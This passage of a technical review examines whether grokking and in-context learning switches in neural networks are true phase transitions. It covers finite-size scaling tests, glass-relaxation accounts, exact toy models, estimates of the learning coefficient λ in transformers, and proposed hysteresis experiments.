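The rise in accuracy looks sharp because of the threshold for counting an answer as correct. With a threshold of 0.001, accuracy climbs from 3% to 25% as the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.01, and from 25% to 99.8% as it falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Both drops in error take the same time, because the error shrinks at a constant exponential rate.

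Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict new values from their similarity to known ones. They could also induce it by adding uninformative inputs. They suggest that any model may grok if both error and complexity guide its search for a solution. These results count against theories that require a neural network, but they agree quite well with an explanation based on the trade-off between fit and simplicity.

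Linear models explain less about the original grokking run, where the loss on unseen equations rose before it fell. In the simplified linear calculation, the generalisation error falls throughout. The transformers that learn modular addition also end with a method they didn't have at the start. Ersoy and Wiesner's trapped linear network also closed its train–test gap abruptly, without ever memorising, and they suggest that "grokking" covers several mechanisms.

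### What a true transition requires

Physicists reserve the term "phase transition" for a change that becomes infinitely sharp as the system becomes infinitely large. No finite network with noise can meet that standard, because the posterior share of a phase changes smoothly with the noise and the weight decay. That share is the ratio of two integrals, both of which vary smoothly with these settings.

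What a researcher can check is how the change depends on size. Suppose N units must all switch together from phase A to phase B, and each contributes x − x_c to the difference in free energy, where x is the setting being varied. The probability of phase B is then

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-N(x-x_c)}}.$$

The share of networks in phase B rises from 10% to 90% over a range of x equal to 4.4/N, which is 0.44 for 10 units and 0.0044 for 1,000. At x_c, half of all networks are in each phase. If we score phase A as 0 and phase B as 1, the variance at x_c is 1/4. The susceptibility, which is N times the variance, peaks there at N/4, so its peak grows with the size of the system.

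Now suppose the units switch independently, each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(x−x_c))). The average over the units follows the same gentle curve for every N, and the peak susceptibility is always 1/4, so this is a smooth crossover. Data from a single network can't distinguish the two cases, because either formula gives a steep curve if the x axis is compressed enough.

Near a first-order transition, networks with the same settings can be in either phase, so their measured values form two groups. First-order transitions also show hysteresis, as in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear networks. Second-order transitions show neither of these signs, but they still sharpen with size and have growing fluctuations.

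### Making the system larger

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to modular addition. They used the prime p as the size of the system, since a larger p means more numbers to represent. They kept the network fixed, as a two-layer transformer of width 128, because varying its width or depth would compare different kinds of model.

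In the main experiment, they trained on 13 primes from 53 to 251, with ten values of f, the fraction of all sums in the training set, and 50 random starts for each combination of prime and f. In a second experiment, they examined values of f from 0.36 to 0.46 more closely, using six primes up to 397. Each run lasted up to 40,000 steps.

They measured the network's internal activity instead of its accuracy. Using sums held back from training, they found the main directions in which the activity of the last hidden layer varied, and calculated

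$$m = \log\frac{\text{share of the variance in the top five directions}}{\text{share in all the others}}.$$

A network that represents numbers with a few waves concentrates its activity in a few directions, so m is high. If the top five directions account for 99% of the variance, m is 4.6. Bi and colleagues averaged m over the end of each run, so they tested for a transition as the amount of data changes, not as training proceeds.

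The rise in m became steeper as p grew. They then compared the spread of m between random starts using

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets denote averages over the 50 runs. If all runs give the same m, U is 2/3, and it changes as they spread out. At a true critical point the shape of the spread is the same for every size, so the curves of U for different sizes should cross there. They crossed at f ≈ 0.39 in the main experiment and at 0.42 in the closer one, with no significant drift as p grew.

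To test for a smooth crossover, they fitted the peak variance of m with a power law in p, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off. The power law fitted better by 11.4 points of AIC, a standard score for comparing fits, and by 16.8 in the closer experiment. If each prime supplied one data point, the levelling-off curve's squared residuals were 2.4 times as large as the power law's in the first case and 16 times as large in the second. The power law also fitted better for subtraction and multiplication.

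The experiments did not settle the order of the transition. In the closer experiment, U became negative for the two largest primes. This can happen when fewer than a third of the runs have switched, because if a fraction q of runs has a high m and the rest have zero, U is 1 − 1/(3q). The negative values therefore hint at a first-order transition, but the measured values of m formed one group instead of the two that such a transition would produce.

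This is the most careful test of grokking so far, but the primes span less than a factor of eight, and the comparison ruled out only one form of crossover, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of zero for m is another weakness. In a magnet, symmetry determines where zero lies, but here m is zero when the two shares happen to be equal. Adding a constant to every m would change U and could move the crossings.

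The 40,000-step limit is a bigger worry. At f = 0.4, a network has about 1,100 training sums for p = 53 and 63,000 for p = 397. With batches of 512, 40,000 steps cover the small set over 10,000 times but the large one only about 325 times. Some of Varma and colleagues' transformers generalised on addition modulo 113 with less than 17% of the sums, after much longer training. Tian's theorem also implies that the required share should fall about fivefold between p = 53 and p = 397, but the crossing stayed near 0.4. The boundary may therefore mark the share of data these networks need to generalise *within 40,000 steps*.

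Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied avalanches, in which a disturbance to one part of the gradient spreads to others, in models of eight sizes. The avalanche sizes followed a common pattern across the models, and an effective dimension calculated from them rose past 1 when generalisation began. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks the same kind of measure through training. Both studies address the jump during training, which Bi and colleagues do not, but a common avalanche pattern is not evidence of two competing phases.

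### Slow relaxation without a barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reject Rubin and colleagues' claim that grokking is a first-order transition. They compare grokking to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to arrange themselves. The glass then moves slowly towards a more stable state without entering a new phase.

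They trained a one-layer transformer on half of all sums modulo 67 and estimated the entropy of every combination of training loss and test accuracy, meaning the logarithm of the volume of weights that produce it. Their method takes a random walk through the possible weights and keeps a running entropy estimate for each combination. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the method steers the walk away from combinations with high estimates. Eventually the walk visits all combinations equally often, and the estimates match the true entropies up to a constant. For simple addition, this took 60 million updates, or around 6,000 hours of GPU time.

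At low training loss, the entropy showed no dip between the memorising and generalising states. The accuracy with the highest entropy also changed continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition should make it jump. AdamW, the ordinary optimiser, stayed far below this accuracy for most of training. When Zhang and colleagues held the weight norm at 30, which largely prevents grokking, AdamW stayed close to it.

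They also built an optimiser, WanD, that is based on a similar random walk but uses only the training loss. With WanD, the network generalised in about 2,000 steps, almost without delay, and the weight norm rose to about 175. The delay therefore depends on the optimiser, and generalisation again did not require the weights to shrink. WanD is sensitive to its settings and has so far been tried only on arithmetic.

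The entropy map gives a direct comparison of volumes, which the estimates of λ could not. On the two tasks that the network can learn, generalising weights fill more space than memorising ones at the same low training loss, within the limits that Zhang and colleagues set on the weights. This supports the Bayesian claim about where the posterior lies. On a third task, x³ + xy² + y, AdamW never generalised, and neither did the highest-entropy states.

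The evidence against a barrier is weaker. The entropy map has only two coordinates, loss and accuracy, and very different weights can share the same values of both. There can therefore be a barrier in the full weight space even when the map is smooth. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) accepts the glass account and describes the generalising states as accessible throughout, which is a stronger claim than the map can support.

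Bi and colleagues argue that a transition explains their shared crossings better than a general slowdown does. The two results could both be right. Zhang and colleagues used half of all the sums, above the boundary near 0.4, so their networks may already have been on the generalising side of a transition in the amount of data. A network there could still relax slowly, like a glass, towards the generalising phase.

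### An exact model with exponents

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved models of grokking exactly. In the simplest, a model has to separate positive from negative numbers using a single adjustable threshold b. No example lies between −ε and ε, and the further out a number is, the rarer it is. Training moves b exponentially towards the mean of the training inputs. If b starts above ε, the test error is

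$$E = \tfrac12\left(1-e^{\varepsilon-b}\right)$$

until b reaches ε, and zero after that.

Suppose ε is 0.1, b starts at 1, the mean is zero and the smallest positive training example is 0.3. The training error reaches zero when b falls below 0.3, at t ≈ 1.2, and the test error reaches zero when b falls below 0.1, at t ≈ 2.3. The model groks because b has to cross a gap that contains test examples but no training examples.

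Just before the test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition with critical exponent 1. When the examples fill two balls in D dimensions, the exponent is (D+1)/2, so for D = 3 the error is proportional to the square of the time remaining. They also studied a harder problem, in which a network learns a rule that sets each cell in a row from its neighbours, and mapped it onto this one.

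The exponents are correct, but they don't describe a collective change. The first model has only one parameter, so nothing in it can sharpen as the system grows. The kink at the end comes from counting right and wrong answers in data with a hard edge. The squared error, which training actually reduces, changes smoothly at that moment, so the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues applies in full. Exponents of 1 or more also mean that the error reaches zero gently. The magnetism of iron, by contrast, vanishes with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.4, so its drop becomes infinitely steep at the end.

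In one version of the cell problem, the error fell by 1/4 in a single jump, which the researchers describe as first-order. But a cell's two neighbours can be in only four combinations, so the jump corresponds to one combination and doesn't require two competing phases.

### Varying the temperature

Two recent studies look for transitions in the posterior itself. They raise the likelihood to a power β before multiplying it by the prior. A small β acts like a high temperature, at which the data hardly matter, and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. If ℓ is the log-likelihood and f is any measured quantity, then

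$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\langle f\rangle = \operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell).$$

Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, uses this identity to show that the average of f can change quickly only where f or ℓ fluctuates strongly. Plummer then sampled three models over a wide range of temperatures: a mixture of bell curves, a regression with a low-rank matrix, and a network with ten hidden units. In the network, the number of active units fell smoothly as β rose. The susceptibility, here β times the variance, peaked in all three models.

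A peak at one size isn't enough, though. Take a single weight w with a Gaussian prior of precision c and a log-likelihood of −½hw². If we measure w², the susceptibility is

$$\frac{2\beta}{(c+\beta h)^2},$$

which peaks at β = c/h. This model has one valley and no transition at any temperature. Plummer doesn't test whether the peaks grow as the models get larger.

In a companion paper, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer studied the first two kinds of model for β between 0.25 and 2. The singular fluctuation fell smoothly, with no peak. Plummer identifies it with the specific heat, which often peaks at a phase transition in physics. But the proof treats the variance of a total as the sum of the separate variances, which ignores the correlations between examples. For a regular model with d weights, the separate variances sum to d, while the variance of the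 total is d/2. The smooth curve therefore can't rule out a peak in the true specific heat, particularly outside that narrow range of β.

### How to judge a new claim

When a phase transition is reported in a network, a useful first question is whether the change occurs as training time, the amount of data or a chosen setting changes.

- Replace any pass-or-fail score with a continuous one. The jump should remain.
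- Repeat the experiment at several sizes, with enough training at each. The change should become sharper, and its fluctuations should keep growing.
- Train many networks at the same setting, close to the jump. In a first-order transition their values should form two groups.
- Move the setting slowly up and then back down. In a first-order transition the network should switch at different points in the two directions.

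A second-order transition has to pass only the first two tests. The transition in the perceptron with weights of ±1 passes all four in theory, but no study has shown that grokking does.

| Claim | What varies | Continuous measure | Sharper with size | Two groups | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with ±1 weights | Data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Predicted |
| Rubin and colleagues | Noise | Yes | Partly | Yes, among hidden units | Not tested |
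| Ersoy and Wiesner | Weight decay | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Bi and colleagues | Data | Yes | Yes, up to p = 397 | No | Not tested |
| *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* | Random start | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
| Wang | Training time | Yes | Common pattern only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski, exact models | Training time | No | No | No | Not tested |
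| Plummer | Temperature | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

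## Do language models show the same trade-off?

A language model usually trains on each piece of text only once, while a grokking network trains on the same few equations repeatedly. The language model's number of training examples therefore grows during training, and the posterior changes with it. This removes one difficulty for the Bayesian view, but it doesn't show that SGD follows the posterior.

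The evidence comes from transformers trained on text or on made-up tasks that require in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the input without changing the weights.

### Stages in the estimated λ

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two attention layers and 3.36 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Pile, a large text collection.

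The other network had 51,717 parameters and did linear regression. Each input was a list of up to eight examples, each a pair of x and y, where y was a weighted sum of the four entries of x, plus noise. The weights in the sum changed from list to list, so the network had to infer them from the examples.

The team smoothed the curve of estimated λ and marked a boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the network between the boundaries.

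| Network | Steps | Estimated λ | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Rose | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Rose | It began to use token positions and learned common short sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Fell | Some attention heads began to focus on the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Rose | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |
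| Regression | 0–1,000 | Rose | It ignored the examples and predicted roughly zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Rose | It learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 | Fell, in two stages | It got worse on unusually large inputs |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. These heads let a model complete an unfamiliar surname the second time it appears. The stages in the table appeared in all five training runs, which had different random starts. In the regression network, standard measures of curvature did not detect three of the four boundaries between stages, so the estimate of λ was measuring more than curvature.

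The stages don't look much like the phases of the toy model, though. Chen and colleagues' autoencoders stayed on a plateau and then jumped. Here the estimate changes for thousands of steps with only brief pauses, and the boundaries between stages are hard to see in the language model's loss. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, but change would also be gradual if there were no separate phases.

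A one-layer language model learned the same token-pair statistics by the same step, 900, but its estimated λ appeared to fall between steps 400 and 900. If λ measures the complexity of what a network has learned, it is unclear why it should rise in one model and fall in the other when both learned the same statistics.

A stricter test would be to use the free energy formula to calculate a critical sample size from the loss and λ on either side of a boundary, then compare it with the number of sequences the network had seen by that point (90,000 at the language model's first boundary). Hoogland and colleagues used the theory to decide where to look for stages, not to predict when they would occur.

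### When loss and λ fall together

From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the regression network kept improving on typical inputs while its estimated λ fell. If we ignore the constants, the posterior would therefore never have favoured the earlier solution.

This is a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which every jump in training corresponds to a switch in the posterior. The toy model hardly tested the hypothesis. The regression network is a case where it can fail, and taken literally, it does. A defender could reply that the constants make up the difference, or that the network drifted within one phase and never jumped.

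Hoogland and colleagues found a likely cause of the fall in λ. The network uses layer normalisation, which rescales the activity between layers, and many of the scaling weights shrank to nearly zero without any weight decay. When a scaling weight is zero, some of the weights after it have little or no effect on the output, which lowers λ.

Free energy favours such a collapse when the loss stays the same, but an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't have started from the more complex solution, as the paper acknowledges. Grokking raises the same difficulty. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim a causal link between λ and the network's development, and they call the falls in λ an open problem.

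### A general method, then a specialised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to a transformer most directly, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a similar regression problem, with eight entries in each x and 16 examples in each sequence. This time they drew the hidden regression weights, which they call a task, from a fixed set of M tasks. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a network with no limit on the number of tasks.

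Two methods solve this problem well. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, treats every task as possible and estimates the hidden weights from the examples. The memorising method averages the M known tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples.

Memorising can take fewer examples than ridge regression. Picking one task out of 64 takes 6 bits of information, and at the paper's noise level the first example supplies up to about 3, so two or three examples can be enough. Ridge regression needs about eight to estimate eight unknown numbers. On a new task, however, the memorising method can only blend the tasks it has memorised.

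Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and later shifted to memorising. Their error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. Networks trained on only a few tasks memorised without first approaching ridge regression. Those trained on 362 or more reached ridge regression and stayed there, while those trained on 182 or 256 ended between memorising and ridge regression.

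This is the reverse of grokking, where the general solution comes last. It is consistent with the link between free energy and generalisation, because that link concerns new data from the same source. New sequences built from the same M tasks count as such data, and the memorising method predicts them better. It does worse only on tasks from outside the set.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour with the free energy formula. If memorising has the lower loss but the higher λ, the posterior concentrates on ridge regression up to a critical sample size. In an invented example with equal constants, a gap of 50 in λ and 0.01 in loss means the posterior switches to memorising at about 54,500 sequences. Adding tasks makes memorising more complex and brings its loss closer to that of ridge regression. If the gap in λ doubles and the gap in loss halves, the switch happens at about 248,500 sequences,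 about 4.6 times as many.

The team tested both parts of this explanation. The loss gap shrank as M grew, which the mathematics nearly guarantees. The estimated λ of the memorising networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour began. This second result is more informative because the estimates could easily have come out differently, which makes it the best evidence from a transformer that loss and λ together shape the course of training.

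This evidence is still indirect. The λ estimates come only from fully trained networks, so they can't show whether a network switched at the predicted time. The estimate for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many tasks. Since λ depends on the data as well as the weights, a network that behaves like ridge regression partway through training on 64 tasks may have a different λ.

The estimate for memorising also levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the method. Beyond that point, the shrinking loss gap alone would have to explain any further change.

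The formula also implies that ridge regression should eventually be replaced, however many tasks there are, but it never was above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too little training, too small a network, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but they reach no firm conclusion.

### Loss against the length of a program

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied the same switch without λ in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They trained transformers on one of three problems: linear regression, classification, or predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn after seeing some draws. The training data for each problem came from a limited set of tasks, and the networks' behaviour lay between memorising those tasks and using a general method.

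They measure complexity by program length. They write code for each method, add whatever data it needs, and compress the result with standard software. The compressed size K is larger for the memorising method, which has to store every task. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\,\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\,\beta}\big),$$

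where ΔL is the advantage of memorising in loss. The network's output should then be an average of the two methods' predictions, with weight 1/(1+e^(−η)) on memorising.

This resembles the free energy comparison, but both terms depend differently on the amount of data. The evidence for the better-fitting method grows more slowly than the amount of data, and the complexity penalty doesn't grow at all, so in Watanabe's formula the penalty would belong to the constant, not to λ log n.

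The researchers fitted the numbers α, β and γ to the outputs of the trained networks. With only these three numbers, the formula reproduced the outputs of 11 training runs at many stages, including combinations of training time and task number left out of the fit. The researchers repeated this with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, 72 maps in all. On average, R² was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

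Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\text{complexity penalty}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty and halving ΔL would delay the switch 16-fold, compared with 4.6-fold in the free energy example. The time to the switch should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn problem, although the last two measured switches strayed from the predicted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the deviation to the learning-rate schedule, whose effect seems to wear off during training.

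They also found that networks with many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising, so some of Carroll and colleagues' networks above the threshold may only have needed more time to memorise. But if there are so many tasks that the two methods give almost the same answers, ΔL is close to zero and the network may never memorise.

The impressive fit doesn't show that training selected between regions of weight space, because the formula describes only the networks' outputs. The fitted constant γ depends on the loss at the start of training and on the training settings, so it absorbs much of what the dynamical view is meant to explain. The curves could look the same if ridge regression came first simply because gradient descent learns it faster.

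The formula also contains no jump. The weight on memorising rises from 10% to 90% as N^(1−α) increases by a fraction of its value at the switch equal to 4.4 divided by the complexity penalty. This increase is 44% for a penalty of 10 and 4.4% for a penalty of 100. The change gets relatively sharper with more tasks, but a single network still passes through every mixture of the two methods. Wurgaft and colleagues call the boundary crossover-like.

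### Strategies that help one another

Networks may also use more than two methods. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from a limited set of Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the paper identified four methods. A network can recall the chains it trained on or infer a new one from the input, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to extend to all four methods but haven't tested this.

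*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation for why in-context learning can appear and then fade. In its task, a network could either read the answer from the input or recall it from the weights. After long training, the networks settled on a mixture of these strategies. In-context learning appeared earlier in training but did not last. The paper argues that it appeared at all because the strategies partly helped each other develop.

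The free energy comparison doesn't account for such help, because each phase's loss and λ don't depend on which other phases the network has visited. The comparison could still be right about which strategy wins. But if cooperation is what makes the temporary strategy appear, then the dynamical view is right that its appearance depends on the path training takes.

### Word counts in a small Shakespeare model

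Some studies of language models use the term "phase transition" without measuring λ or free energy. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write one character at a time, using the roughly 1.1 million characters of Tiny Shakespeare. They sampled text from five runs throughout training and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

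The average length of correct words grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters in an S-shaped curve. The number of different incorrect words peaked near step 250 and then fell sharply. The loss curves showed nothing unusual.

Their main evidence is a change in how regularly correct words appear. They cut the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. Purely random, rare events would give a ratio of 1, and the researchers read a lower ratio as a sign of hidden order. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose.

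This flip follows from the model getting more words right and does not require any hidden order. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1−p), so the ratio of variance to mean is 1−p for correct words and, by the same calculation, p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones.

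Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts was from random, and they treat this as independent confirmation. With a fixed window, however, that measure also changes with p. A simple check would be to shuffle the generated words before cutting the text into windows. If the flip still appears, it does not depend on word order.

The method of generating text may have made the change look more abrupt than it was. By default, the model always wrote its most probable next character, so its output could switch suddenly while the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. The paper is also inconsistent about when the transition happened, giving epochs 230–250 in one place and step 350 in another. The model did learn to write words, perhaps quickly, but a smooth rise in the probability of correct words, or a change that grew no sharper in larger models, would be evidence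 against a phase transition.

### Models with a billion parameters

Larger models are harder to study because few research groups can train them repeatedly. Much of the work uses Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition. The paper follows a document's internal representation from layer to layer, measuring how far the document's average lies from that of other documents and how many directions its tokens vary in. Eight trained models from five families all ended in the same small region of the plane defined by these two measures. Most of 156 networks with random weights drifted away from that region.

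This work defines a phase as the place where the path through the layers ends up. The definition doesn't involve fit, complexity or the volume of weight space. The result may be useful for telling trained networks from untrained ones, but it doesn't bear on free energy, even though it is described in terms of phase transitions.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) applied a different internal measure to 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the measure averaged about 40 before step 256 and 66 from then on. There was no checkpoint between steps 128 and 256, so it is unclear how abrupt the rise was. In Pythia-1.4B the measure did not change significantly, so whether that model went through a transition currently depends on the measure used. A true transition should get sharper as models get larger, and these results show the opposite, but two models are too few to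 establish a trend.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia with GPT-2-style models and finds the same behavioural phases in all of them. If models learn simple patterns first, as both the Bayesian and the dynamical views predict, they should learn in a common order.

The 2026 study closest to the theory is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, by Ji, Wang and Sun. It uses all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how the model learns to close nested brackets. For each of the 144 components (attention heads and the processing blocks between them), the researchers measured how much removing it changed the predictions and how tightly the predictions constrain its weights.

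The two measurements tended to change together from one checkpoint to the next, with a median correlation of 0.51, though most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. The study therefore links the geometry of the loss to what the components do. But the model learned the task gradually and only in part, reaching 59.5% accuracy with four types of bracket, so there was no clear jump that free energy could explain.

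Ji and colleagues also give a reason to distrust estimates of λ for models of this size. With the usual settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times its own magnitude and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer explores the neighbourhood of the trained solution. Pulling it towards that solution strongly enough to prevent this makes the estimate reflect only the prior. They avoided the problem by computing only the part of the estimate that comes from curvature, separately for each component.

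The largest language model whose overall λ these studies tracked through training is Hoogland and colleagues' model, with 3.36 million parameters. Pythia-1B is about 300 times larger, but its tracking covers only the curvature part, one component at a time. Ji and colleagues mention applications of λ and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, but don't say whether these models were tracked through training.

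### A test using fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and narrower set of data. It suits the question because researchers can start many runs from the same weights and choose exactly how much data each one gets. They would also need an order parameter, a single number that shows which phase the model is in, such as the probability it assigns to the new behaviour.

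Carroll and colleagues' regression networks would be a good place to begin, because both methods are known exactly. Researchers could take a network that has memorised 64 tasks, train it on more and more tasks until it returns to ridge regression, and then reduce the number again. The order parameter would be the distance between the network's predictions and those of each method.

If two phases compete across a barrier, the network should switch back at a smaller number of tasks than it first switched at. If it only blends the two methods, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, it should retrace the same curve, given enough time to settle at each step. Estimating λ on both sides of the switch would then show whether the free energy formula predicts the correct switching point.
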